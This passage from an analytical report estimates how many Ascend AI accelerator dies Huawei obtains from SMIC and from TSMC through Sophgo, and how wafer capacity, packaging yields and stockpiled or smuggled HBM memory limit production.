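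Squaring the yield is equivalent to doubling the area. At 0.24 defects per square centimetre, a stack of two 400 mm² dies would work 15% of the time, the same as a single 800 mm² die. For half of those stacks to work, SMIC would have to cut its defect density to about 0.09, the level TSMC reported for its 7nm process. For stacks of two 800 mm² dies, it would have to reach about 0.04.

SMIC could avoid much of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding only good ones. At a 12% yield, 100 upper and 100 lower dies would include 12 good ones of each kind, enough for 12 working stacks instead of one or two. Some machines can place individually tested dies onto a wafer, and Epoch AI notes that export controls don't cover them. But Epoch AI believes LogicFolding depends mainly on machines that fuse two whole wafers, so a good die can end up bonded to a bad one. Testing first is probably also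 harder when each die holds only part of a circuit.

The Kirin 9050 Pro shows that Huawei and its suppliers can make folded chips well enough to sell them in a flagship phone, but not how many stacks they discard. It is also easier to stack than an Ascend. Its lower die is partly cache, and memory tolerates defects better than logic does. Heat is harder to remove from a stack, and a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, whereas an Ascend draws hundreds.

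Adding layers would reduce yields further. Huawei's plans for its phone chips include a sharp rise in transistor density in 2031, which Epoch AI thinks could require more than two layers. If the dies are stacked untested and 70% of them work, a third layer would reduce the share of working stacks from 49% to 34%. If only 38% of the dies work, the share would fall from about 15% to less than 6%.

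## TSMC-made dies in the Ascend 910B and 910C

TSMC made two to three million dies for the 910B and 910C, years after it had officially stopped supplying Huawei. This stock is often called the die bank. Huawei has never published how many of the accelerators it sold in 2024 and 2025 contained these dies.

### The orders through Sophgo

TSMC's direct business with Huawei ended in mid-September 2020. According to CSIS, the US government then intended its export controls of October 2022 and October 2023 to stop all other Chinese designers of advanced AI chips from using TSMC too. Huawei still obtained TSMC-made dies because another company ordered them.

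Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the cryptocurrency-mining equipment maker Bitmain, ordered wafers from TSMC as if the chip were its own product, and the dies ended up in Ascend accelerators. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, dates the production to 2023 and 2024.

CSIS refers to "shell companies" in the plural, so Sophgo may not have been the only route. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis also believed in September 2025 that Huawei was getting other chips from TSMC through shell companies: network switches for its CloudMatrix 384 supernode and a server processor, the Kunpeng 930, on TSMC's more advanced 5nm process. If so, TSMC has also helped Ascend production indirectly, because SMIC would otherwise have had to use some of its own wafers for those chips.

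TechInsights exposed the Ascend orders in October 2024. It took apart at least one of Huawei's top accelerators and found a 910B die made by TSMC, according to anonymous sources cited in Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). TSMC notified the US authorities, began an internal investigation, stopped making and shipping the chip, and stopped supplying Sophgo. The US government later sanctioned Sophgo.

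In a statement quoted by TechPowerUp, Sophgo said it had "never been engaged in any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei". It also said that it had complied with all export laws and had given TSMC a detailed report of its own investigation. The denial is hard to believe. *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) cites two people interviewed by Reuters who said that Sophgo's chip matched the one in the 910B. If the denial were true, a huge number of Sophgo's dies would have reached Huawei without even indirect dealings between the two companies.

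The same Reuters report, from April 2025, said that the US Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo and that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more. The rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). In December 2025, the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2025) credited the department with "holding TSMC accountable", but no fine or settlement appears to have become public since.

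### The Foundry Rule

The Commerce Department had already changed the rules for foundries in January 2025. Under its Foundry Due Diligence Rule, officials presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless its designer has approved or authorised status. A foundry or packaging company must overcome that presumption to handle any other designer's chips. CSIS thought the rule would probably keep Huawei from using TSMC, even through complicated chains of shell companies. It still saw a risk that an approved designer would act as a go-between, or that Huawei would try the same approach at Samsung or Intel.

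It soon became uncertain whether the Foundry Rule would be enforced, Alper reported for Reuters, because it refers to another Biden-era regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration said it didn't plan to enforce. In July 2026, a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) argued that a loophole was still open. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China then asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, to make clear that the Foundry Rule still applied, according to the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026).

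BIS tightened the rule that November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that foundries and packaging companies now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption. According to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026), foundries can no longer rely on a customer's own specifications to judge how powerful a design is. Sophgo's order presumably got through because of such reliance. In response to the tightened rule, TSMC has reportedly paused shipments to Chinese chip designers, including chips made on its much older 16nm process.

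### How a laboratory can tell a TSMC die from an SMIC die

TSMC and SMIC versions of the 910B can't be physically identical, though they may do the same job, because the spacing of gates and wires depends on the foundry's process. Huawei therefore couldn't send TSMC's masks to SMIC. Its engineers would have had to lay out the circuits again using SMIC's standard cells, the small blocks of transistors from which designers assemble a chip.

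Companies often leave tiny letters, logos or test patterns on a die. These markings are the quickest clue to its origin, and they helped TechInsights trace the Kirin 9000s to SMIC. But they are also the easiest clue to remove or fake, and Sophgo had submitted this chip under its own name.

The dimensions of the circuitry are much harder to disguise. Gates are about 6 nm further apart on SMIC's N+2 than on TSMC's N6, a close relative of the company's original 7nm process. Across 100 gates, that adds up to about 600 nm, which is easy to see in an electron microscope. The M1 wiring pitch and cell height also differ, and each foundry arranges the fins and contacts inside the cells in its own way. A forger would have to redesign the whole chip to imitate these features.

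By the same measurements, a logic cell with the same width in gates takes up about 16% more area on N+2 than on N6, so the two versions of the 910B probably differ in size unless Huawei also changed the circuits. The published area of 665.61 mm² may be right for only one of them. If it describes the TSMC version and every part of SMIC's die is 16% larger, SMIC's die would measure about 772 mm². A wafer would then hold about 68 dies instead of 80, and a 20% yield would give 14 good ones instead of 16.

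TechInsights has published its conclusion that TSMC made the dies, but not its measurements. In August, it announced that it had finished its initial analyses of the 910C and released them to subscribers (TechInsights, 2025). Outsiders therefore can't check exactly how it identified TSMC, but TSMC's response supports the finding. TSMC has the order records and strong reason to deny a false report, yet it has not disputed that it made the dies.

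### How many dies TSMC made

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million. According to Claims Journal, Lennart Heim of RAND, an American research institute, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design and that the chips had probably reached Huawei. McGuire and the House Select Committee on China also say nearly 3 million, but may be repeating one of the other estimates. The officials' figure is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the higher ones.

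Huawei's spending provides a rough check on the number of dies. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7nm wafers from TSMC through Sophgo in 2024. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but $10,000 per 7nm wafer is plausible. At that price, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, with room for 4 million dies of 665.61 mm².

The share of those 4 million dies that would work depends on TSMC's defect density. The yield would be 55% at 0.09 defects per square centimetre, N7's early figure, or 63% if the process had improved to 0.07 by 2023. The last column of the table also includes dies with one dead core, using the earlier assumption that 25 cores fill 60% of the die's area.

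| Price per wafer | Wafers for $500 million | Fully working dies at 0.09 | Fully working dies at 0.07 | At most one dead core, at 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 62,500 | 2.7 million | 3.1 million | 3.7 million |
| $10,000 | 50,000 | 2.2 million | 2.5 million | 3.0 million |
| $12,000 | 41,700 | 1.8 million | 2.1 million | 2.5 million |

The $500 million therefore fits well with the officials' figure of more than 2 million dies. To get 2.9 million fully working dies at $10,000 per wafer, TSMC would have needed a yield of about 73%, which implies a defect density of just under 0.05, very low even for TSMC. A lower yield would be enough if wafers cost nearer $8,000 or if the 2.9 million includes dies with a dead core, which Huawei can also sell. The $500 million might also cover only part of the order, because Epoch AI dates the purchase to 2024 and McGuire says that production began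 in 2023.

The 2.9 million figure could include every die on the wafers, even the faulty ones. In that case, only 1.6 to 1.8 million would work fully, and each wafer would have cost almost $13,800. However, Patel and colleagues treat the dies as usable, and CSIS assumes that 2 million are enough for 1 million 910Cs before packaging losses. Neither explains whether anyone had tested the dies.

The fine of "$1 billion or more" that Reuters reported doesn't help settle the matter. It matches twice $500 million, but one number may have been calculated from the other.

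### What the 910C teardowns found

The 910C went into mass production in early 2025, after TSMC had stopped making the dies. TechInsights found TSMC dies in "multiple samples" of the 910C, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). It also found high-bandwidth memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, which Huawei had somehow bought or stockpiled.

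The full Bloomberg report, reposted on a forum as *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, adds that the Samsung and SK Hynix memory was found in two different samples, so there were at least two samples, but the total is unclear. TSMC told Bloomberg that the dies appeared to be the ones TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, rather than anything newer. This is consistent with a stockpile and gives no sign that TSMC had resumed production.

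Two samples are very weak evidence about hundreds of thousands of accelerators. If half of all 910Cs contained SMIC dies, two packages chosen at random would both have TSMC dies a quarter of the time. Even if only 22% of packages had TSMC dies, both would have them 5% of the time. Five samples would be much more informative, because if fewer than 55% of packages had TSMC dies, all five would have them less than 5% of the time.

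TechInsights' samples weren't random either. The company had them by August 2025, so they came from the first months of production, when Huawei still had plenty of TSMC dies. Several may have come from the same batch. Huawei could have used TSMC dies for some customers and SMIC dies for others.

The teardowns prove that Huawei put TSMC dies into at least some 910Cs. The House Select Committee made a broader statement in December 2025, that the available evidence suggests Huawei's flagship chip "was not made in China, but in Taiwan and South Korea". That may be true of most 910Cs, but the teardowns covered too few chips to show it.

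### Why shipments do not reveal SMIC's yield

Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and expected it to ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. If 75% of 910Cs and 80% of 910Bs survive packaging, the 2025 shipments would have used about 1.9 million dies. The 2024 shipments would have used another 0.6 million if they were all 910Bs, or 1.0 million if half were 910Cs.

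The total for the two years is therefore 2.6 to 2.9 million dies, almost exactly SemiAnalysis's estimate of the die bank. Huawei could, in principle, have built all of those accelerators without any dies from SMIC. If TSMC supplied only 2 million usable dies, SMIC must have made at least 0.6 to 0.9 million.

A calculation that ignores TSMC can go badly wrong. Zafar's account of the Morgan Stanley forecast has SMIC processing 7,000 wafers a month for Ascend in 2025. That is 84,000 wafers a year, with room for 6.7 million dies. The yield of saleable dies then depends on how many of the 1.9 million dies in the 2025 accelerators came from SMIC:

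| SMIC's share of the dies | Dies from SMIC | Apparent yield |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.9 million | 29% |
| Half | 0.97 million | 14% |
| One tenth | 0.19 million | 3% |

The 29% in the top row would be correct only if Huawei had left its TSMC dies in storage all year. The teardowns show that it didn't, so the 29% doesn't support the two banks' estimate of 30%, even though the figures are close.

Calculating SMIC's yield from accelerator shipments can also underestimate it. Huawei was short of memory in 2025, so SMIC may have made working dies that Huawei couldn't yet turn into accelerators. Those dies wouldn't appear in shipments, and a reliable figure for TSMC's share wouldn't correct for them.

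### Did SMIC make many of the dies, or almost none?

McGuire suggests that TSMC may have made the vast majority of 910B and 910C dies, and SMIC few or none. Huawei's roadmap gives its new chips for 2026, the 950PR and 950DT, less processing power than the 910C. Companies don't usually follow their best chip with a weaker one. McGuire takes this as a possible sign that Huawei has trouble making advanced AI chips in China and that the 910C's performance depended on TSMC.

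The roadmap is consistent with this explanation, but also with a 20% yield at SMIC. Huawei would have had good reason to switch to smaller dies even if SMIC had been producing the larger die for two years.

The yield reports from Reuters, CSIS and ChosunBiz also count against McGuire's suggestion. Their sources could be wrong about the numbers, but they are less likely to have all been describing a production line that had made almost nothing.

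Patel and colleagues take nearly the opposite view from McGuire. They forecast that SMIC would make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for almost 1.5 million accelerators. With TSMC's 2.9 million, Huawei would have had 5.4 million dies, about twice as many as it needed for both years' shipments.

This forecast fits poorly with other parts of the same article. If SMIC made 2.5 million dies in 2025, it could have supplied all of that year's accelerators alone, but Patel and colleagues say that output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the die bank. They also estimate that with enough memory, Huawei could have made 1.175 million accelerators in 2025 from all its available dies, fewer than the 1.5 million they attribute to SMIC alone. The larger number may include some TSMC dies, or it may describe what SMIC could have made if it had given Ascend more wafers.

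SMIC probably made hundreds of thousands of usable Ascend dies in 2024 and 2025, possibly more, but most of the dies in accelerators finished in those years probably came from TSMC. Nobody has published a count by foundry. The evidence for TSMC's larger share is the size of the die bank and the lack of any other convincing explanation for such high shipments at a 20% yield.

### When the TSMC dies run out

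In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the die bank to run out within nine months, or by about June 2026. Bloomberg reported in October that SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei had enough TSMC dies for the 910C through the end of 2025. Epoch AI wrote in 2026 that Huawei used much of its foreign stockpile in 2025. In its production model, Epoch AI assumes the rest runs out by the end of 2026, but it hasn't seen Huawei's inventory.

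Huawei was apparently still selling 910Cs in 2026. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported in August that none were left to buy. Huawei could have used up its stock of TSMC-made dies, but a memory shortage or strong demand could also explain the sellout. If SMIC could make 910C dies in large numbers, running out of TSMC's would not by itself have stopped production.

Epoch AI's forecast implies a rough minimum for SMIC's contribution. Epoch estimates that Huawei has enough older foreign memory to make about 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026. At a 75% packaging yield, those would need about 1.1 million dies, bringing the 2024–2026 total to 3.7–4.1 million. Even if all 2.9 million TSMC dies were usable, SMIC would have to supply at least 0.8 million, a little over a fifth of the total. If TSMC supplied only 2 million, SMIC's share would be about half.

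McGuire could be right about the accelerators Huawei had sold when he wrote. But if Huawei makes that many 910Cs in 2026, "few or none" can't be true of the whole production run. The weak point in this calculation is the 430,000 figure, which Epoch AI derives from estimates of stockpiled and smuggled memory and describes as partly speculative. Without those extra 910Cs, the minimum for SMIC could fall back to zero.

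Shipments of the Ascend 950 should be a better guide to SMIC's production than those of the 910B or 910C, because TSMC had stopped making Sophgo's chip more than a year before the 950PR went on sale. Huawei could have obtained TSMC dies another way, but there is no public evidence of any in a 950.

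## Wafer capacity and the share given to Ascend

SMIC's output of Ascend dies depends on how many wafers it gives to Ascend and how many good dies each wafer yields. Estimates of the yield differ by a factor of two or three. The number of wafers is even less certain, because outsiders disagree about how much 7nm-class capacity SMIC has and know very little about how it divides that capacity among its customers.

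### How many advanced wafers SMIC can process

CSIS's figure of 20,000 wafers a month describes 7nm production at SMIC's SN2 plant around the end of 2024. CSIS also says SMIC had enough DUV lithography machines for 85,000 wafers a month, but that figure covers all chips with fin-shaped transistors, including the 14nm chips SMIC makes at another plant, SN1. It also counts only DUV lithography machines. A 7nm wafer goes through lithography more times than a 14nm wafer, so the same machines would process fewer than 85,000 wafers a month if SMIC used them all for 7nm.

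SMIC was aiming for 50,000 7nm wafers a month by the end of 2025, according to CSIS's sources. Patel and colleagues expected it to come close, estimating 45,000 a month for all nodes at 7nm and below by then, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these estimates conservative.

Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* gave a much lower figure in February 2026, citing two people who said China as a whole was making fewer than 20,000 wafers of relatively advanced chips. The article doesn't give a time period, but Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years* treats the figures as monthly.

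If Nikkei Asia's sources were right, China's advanced output was no higher than CSIS had reported more than a year earlier, although SMIC should have been near 50,000 by then. SMIC may have missed its target, or the sources may have had an old number. Both figures could also be right, because Patel and colleagues estimated what SMIC's lines could process, whereas Nikkei Asia reported output. New machines take months to set up and fill with wafers. SMIC was also moving some production to N+3, which takes more steps per wafer, so the same machines finish fewer wafers.

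An estimate from the bank UBS partly supports the lower figure. UBS estimates that China can produce 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month at 22/28nm and below, and Tom's Hardware infers that 7nm capacity must be considerably smaller. But UBS's range looks low for a category that includes 28nm chips, which several Chinese plants make, so the bank may have been counting something narrower.

| Estimate from | Period | Wafers a month | What it counts |
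|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | End of 2024 | 20,000 | SMIC's 7nm production |
| CSIS | End of 2024 | 85,000 | Lithography machines for all FinFET chips at SN1 and SN2 |
| CSIS | End of 2025 | 50,000 | SMIC's target for 7nm |
| Patel and colleagues | End of 2025 | 45,000 | SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 60,000 | The same |
| Patel and colleagues | 2027 | 80,000 | The same |
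| Nikkei Asia | Early 2026 | Under 20,000 | China's output of relatively advanced chips |
| UBS, via Tom's Hardware | Early 2026 | 30,000–50,000 | China's capacity at 22/28nm and below |

SMIC's reports don't list advanced capacity separately. According to AnySilicon, a semiconductor industry website, SMIC could process the equivalent of about 1.097 million 200 mm wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, or about 488,000 of the 300 mm wafers used for Ascend. During that quarter, it added capacity for about 8,000 more 300 mm wafers a month. To reach 60,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2026, SMIC would have to add 15,000 over the year. The 8,000 could be about half of that increase, or could all be for older chips.

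SMIC's strong sales are also a poor guide to Ascend's share of its wafer capacity. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) quotes co-CEO Zhao Haijun as saying that AI-related demand exceeded expectations in the third quarter. But the chips he named were power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which go into AI servers alongside the accelerators and don't need a 7nm process.

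### Why SMIC couldn't use all its lithography machines

In late 2024, SMIC was making 20,000 7nm wafers a month, though it had enough lithography machines for several times as many FinFET wafers of all types. According to CSIS, a shortage of American tools for etching, deposition, inspection and metrology limited its output.

Other Chinese factories had the machines SMIC lacked, because the US had barred some tools only from particular buyers or uses. The chipmakers SiEn and Pensun, and a Huawei factory in Dongguan, could buy tools that SMIC could not. According to CSIS, SiEn and Pensun told American suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14nm, and denied any affiliation with Huawei. One source described their approach as "buy everything you can, while you can". The two companies didn't have enough customers to keep the equipment in use, and some of it never ran.

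Huawei arranged for the equipment to go to SN2. The parties negotiated the sale in the last quarter of 2024 and completed it in the first quarter of 2025. CSIS's sources believed that all the machines SMIC wanted were then installed or waiting on site. Moving them legally would have required a new export licence, but CSIS points out that SMIC was already breaking American rules by using US equipment to make 7nm chips.

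This account comes from anonymous sources, and nobody has published a list of the machines. If it is accurate, records of toolmakers' sales to SMIC understate the equipment it can use. But the transfer was partly a one-off gain, because SMIC can't count on finding as many idle machines again.

Floor space then became the main limit. SMIC had said that SN1 and SN2 together could hold capacity for 85,000 wafers a month and that it would split production evenly between them, or about 42,500 each. To reach 50,000 at 7nm, SMIC would have to fit more into SN2 or use another site, and CSIS wondered whether that site would be SN1. Three people later told Nikkei Asia that SMIC was trying to reproduce its advanced process in Beijing, with co-CEO Liang Mong-song as the top technical adviser.

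SMIC has also been able to stockpile foreign machines because the US and its allies impose export controls at different times. Patel and colleagues explain that Washington usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its equipment controls because their countries have their own. Those countries often match the US controls six months later or not at all, and Chinese factories can order years' worth of equipment in the meantime. Many important Japanese suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue in China. Some machines were never off limits. As of September 2025, ASML could still sell its NXT:1980 DUV machines, which can produce 7nm chips, to China, including to some SMIC plants.

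A stockpile doesn't remove the need for spare parts, which ChosunBiz reported in 2024 were hard to get. It can also support only limited growth. According to Nikkei Asia's sources, China wants to reach 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years, and one source mentioned a target of another 500,000 by 2030. That would be slightly more than SMIC's entire capacity for all types of chips in mid-2026. An executive at a foreign toolmaker that supplies SMIC told Nikkei Asia that rapid expansion would be difficult with so many equipment restrictions.

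### Factories outside SMIC

Huawei is building up its own chip manufacturing. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They believe Huawei owns and runs several factories that appear to be separate companies, and cite reporting that these factories could together produce more than SMIC in 2026.

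Nikkei Asia describes the factories more modestly. One, PengXinWei, is a research base with pilot lines where Huawei can test chips and processes. Another, Dongguan Guangmao Technologies, dates only from late 2023 and aims to make chips more advanced than 10nm, with support from Huawei and the city government. A third, the former memory maker JHICC, lets Chinese suppliers test new equipment and materials on a working line. Nikkei Asia doesn't report that any of these factories makes advanced chips in volume, though they may become important to Ascend.

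Hua Hong Group, China's second-largest chipmaker, seems closer to doing so. Its subsidiary Huali was preparing a 7nm process at Fab 6, a plant in Shanghai, according to *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), a Reuters report published in Dawn. Two sources said Huali planned to start with a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. The AI chip designer Biren was already using the line for test chips. In August, James still described SMIC as China's only 7nm-class foundry.

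Fab 6 had previously made 22nm and 28nm chips, and Reuters couldn't establish how Huali had advanced so far. Three of its sources said that Huawei had worked with Huali on the process. Ahmad and Wagner say that SMIC is licensing both N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong on government orders. They don't say how they know this, and neither company has confirmed it. A licence would explain Huali's rapid progress, and Huawei could also have helped.

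Washington has tried to slow the project. In May 2026, DIGITIMES reported that the Commerce Department had sent several large toolmakers "is-informed" letters, which tell a company that particular exports require a licence. Hua Hong has meanwhile reorganised, with its listed company, Hua Hong Grace, acquiring 97.5% of Huali in September, according to Chen (2026), *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*.

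If Huali processed only 3,000 wafers a month and matched SMIC's 20% yield on dies the size of the 910B's, it would still make 576,000 good dies a year. Its early yield would probably be lower, and its first known customer is Biren, not Huawei. But Ascend could benefit if Huali takes other designers' orders and leaves more of SMIC's wafers for Huawei.

### Phones, rival designers and Ascend

Phone processors probably take the most wafers. Huawei reportedly expected to sell 60 million phones in 2024. At the 50 to 70% yield that CSIS gives for phone chips, making their processors would take about 12,000 to 17,000 of the 20,000 wafers a month that SMIC was processing by the end of that year.

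That leaves 3,000 to 8,000 wafers a month for everything else. If Ascend got all of them, a 20% yield would give about 0.6 to 1.5 million good dies a year. The true number was probably lower, because Huawei also needs 7nm chips for laptops, servers and telecommunications equipment, and SMIC has other customers. But if Huawei sold fewer phones than it expected, more wafers would have been available for Ascend.

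Huawei also has a commercial reason to favour phones. At a 60% yield, one N+2 wafer produces about 275 Kirin 9020 processors. At a 20% yield, the same wafer produces enough dies for eight Ascend 910Cs, before packaging losses. To make the two uses equally profitable, Huawei would have to earn as much from each accelerator as from about 34 phones. Patel and colleagues argue that favouring phones makes little strategic sense, because Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi and Oppo can still have their processors made at TSMC. If Huawei sold fewer phones, these competitors could fill the gap without using SMIC's wafers.

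Huawei's newest phones may need even more silicon, because the stacked Kirin 9050 Pro uses two dies, reportedly one from the N+2 line and one from the N+3 line.

Other AI chip designers want the same capacity. They used to go to TSMC or Samsung by default, but American restrictions have pushed them towards SMIC. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) treats limited manufacturing capacity as a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than chip design.

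Two people told Nikkei Asia that central and local governments help determine how much wafer capacity each chip designer receives, so price isn't the only factor. Huawei has the strongest support, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head, Sugon and smaller designers such as Moore Threads and MetaX. CSIS thinks Huawei can also use its influence over SMIC to restrict its competitors' share. Whether or not CSIS is right, Huawei can probably get more wafers for Ascend if the government considers it a priority, even if using them for phones would be more profitable.

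Nobody has published reliable figures for each company's share. One set that circulates in China gives Huawei 43% of N+2 capacity and Cambricon 9 to 11%. It appears in TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a pseudonymous column from July 2026 that gives no source for the numbers. The column also puts Huawei at 15,000 of 70,000 wafers a month, which would be only 21%. Both companies' percentages would fit a total of 35,000, so the writer may have combined shares from one estimate with a capacity target from another. Even a correct figure for Huawei would cover its phone chips as well as Ascend.

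Few estimates cover Ascend alone. According to Zafar, Morgan Stanley forecast that Ascend would get 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, which is 35% of CSIS's capacity figure or 16% of the 45,000 that Patel and colleagues expected. In Patel and colleagues' baseline scenario, Ascend uses at most 20,000 wafers a month to make "millions of Ascend die per month". That can't be right for dies the size of the 910B's, because 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million, so they probably meant millions per year.

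### Share and yield together

The number of good dies SMIC makes for Ascend in a year is:

wafers per month × 12 × Ascend's share × dies per wafer × die yield

With 20,000 wafers a month and 80 dies per wafer, SMIC has room for 19.2 million dies of the 910B's size each year. At a 20% yield, 3.84 million would work if every wafer went to Ascend. If Ascend got 5% of the wafers, only 192,000 would. The table shows good dies per year at other shares and yields:

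| Die yield | 5% of wafers | 25% of wafers | 50% of wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 192,000 | 960,000 | 1.92 million |
| 40% | 384,000 | 1.92 million | 3.84 million |
| 60% | 576,000 | 2.88 million | 5.76 million |

Raising the yield from 20% to 60% triples output, but raising Ascend's share of wafers from 5% to 50% multiplies it by ten. SMIC would make 1.92 million good dies with a 20% yield and half the wafers, or with a 40% yield and a quarter of them. Estimating the number of dies Huawei gets from the yield, or the yield from the number of dies, therefore requires knowing the share. Huawei and the government can change the share much faster than engineers can remove defects, although every wafer they move to Ascend is one fewer for phones or other customers.

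Total capacity matters just as much. With 45,000 wafers a month instead of 20,000, every number in the table would be 2.25 times as large. Patel and colleagues' forecast of 2.5 million SMIC-made dies in 2025 would also be easier to believe. At a 20% yield, it requires 13,000 wafers a month. That is 65% of CSIS's figure of 20,000, which is hard to believe if phones were already taking more than half. It is only 29% of 45,000, but SMIC wasn't expected to reach that capacity until the end of the year.

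The same arithmetic also supports their claim that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its capacity. At 60,000 wafers a month, a 9% share would give just over a million good dies a year even at a 20% yield.

The Ascend 950 needs fewer wafers because its dies are smaller, and about 143 fit on each wafer. The 1.07 million 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take 2.14 million good dies. Making those dies would require about 6,200 wafers a month at a 20% yield, or 3,300 at 38%, not counting packaging losses. SMIC could supply either amount even if Nikkei Asia's low figure for advanced output were correct, as long as enough of the line could run N+3.

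Epoch AI identifies memory, rather than wafers, as the main limit on Ascend production in 2026. This can be reconciled with Liang and Li, and with Nikkei Asia, which calls insufficient advanced capacity a key bottleneck for China. Huawei gets wafers first and other designers share what remains, so a wafer shortage can hold back China's AI chip industry as a whole without holding back Huawei.

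## Packaging and memory limits on finished accelerators

A good die from SMIC becomes a finished accelerator only if it survives packaging and Huawei has memory to package with it. Since 2025, that memory appears to have been harder to get than the dies. As long as memory remains scarcer, a better yield at SMIC adds few or no finished accelerators.

### From good dies to a working 910C

The 910C's main silicon parts are two compute dies and eight memory stacks of 16 GB each. The packaging plant mounts them side by side on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring but no transistors. Thousands of connections carry data between the dies and the memory. A few bad joints or one cracked stack can ruin the whole package.

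About 75% of 910Cs work after packaging, according to CSIS's industry sources. At that rate, 2 million good dies would make 1 million packages, of which about 750,000 would work. The 250,000 failed packages would contain 500,000 good dies and 2 million memory stacks, which would be lost unless the plant could salvage some of them. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80%, which would give 800,000 working accelerators.

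CSIS doesn't say whether Huawei tests the dies before assembly, but the 75% figure implies that it does. Each package needs two good dies, so even with perfect assembly, a 75% package yield requires about 87% of the dies going in to be good (0.87² ≈ 0.75). SMIC's die yield is far below that, and TSMC's probably was too. If Huawei used untested dies at a 20% yield, only 4% of packages would contain two good ones.

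A 75% packaging yield can result from a small failure rate per part. If every loss came from mounting the ten parts, and each part carried the same risk, the plant would be mounting about 97% of them successfully. At 99% per part, the packaging yield would be 90%. The Ascend 950DT has four memory stacks instead of eight, so it may be easier to assemble. Later chips could be harder to assemble if they have larger dies or more dies per package.

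### Foreign memory bought before the controls

AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* describes HBM as effectively mandatory for high-performance AI accelerators. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron dominate the supply.

Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies began stockpiling Samsung's HBM early in 2024 in anticipation of American controls, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM*. China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half of that year. CSIS called Washington's approach "attacking without the surprise" because the plan leaked to Bloomberg in August but didn't take effect until December.

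The Commerce Department announced the controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues. They put China's total purchases at 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs before packaging losses, or about 1.2 million at a 75% packaging yield.

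Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of this memory, or 10.4 million stacks. By the end of 2025, in this model, Huawei had used 7.6 million of them in 910Bs and 910Cs, including those lost in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million would support another 280,000 910Cs in 2026. That estimate is very sensitive to the assumptions, falling to about 215,000 with CSIS's packaging yield, or to 150,000 if Huawei received 70% of the stacks.

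Most of the stockpile is HBM2E, which is older than HBM3 and HBM3E. Patel and colleagues describe the controls as covering anything more advanced than HBM2E. In a later SemiAnalysis article, *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) describe them as covering HBM2E too. The later description fits events better, because if HBM2E had been exempt, Huawei could have kept buying 910C memory legally and Samsung would have had no reason to rush.

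### Smuggled memory

Some HBM has continued to reach China. Patel and colleagues accused CoAsia Electronics and Faraday of supplying it attached to non-functional chips, but believed this trade had stopped by September 2025 because the companies' revenues had returned to normal.

Epoch AI uses those revenues to estimate how much memory was smuggled. It treats sales above the usual level as restricted HBM, converts them to gigabytes at $15 each, and assigns 80% to Huawei. By this method, memory smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for 150,000 more 910Cs, raising the 2026 figure from 280,000 to 430,000. Memory smuggled in 2026 would be enough for another 80,000 950DTs. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative.

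*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes a more elaborate route that came to light in November 2026. A smuggler's design firm makes processors too weak for any data centre to want, and packaging companies elsewhere in Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them. The American rules ban exports of loose HBM, but a finished package counts as a processor, so the memory can travel to Hong Kong under the processor's export code. Couriers take the packages into mainland China, where workshops heat them until the solder softens and lift off the memory. Many stacks crack or warp on the way.

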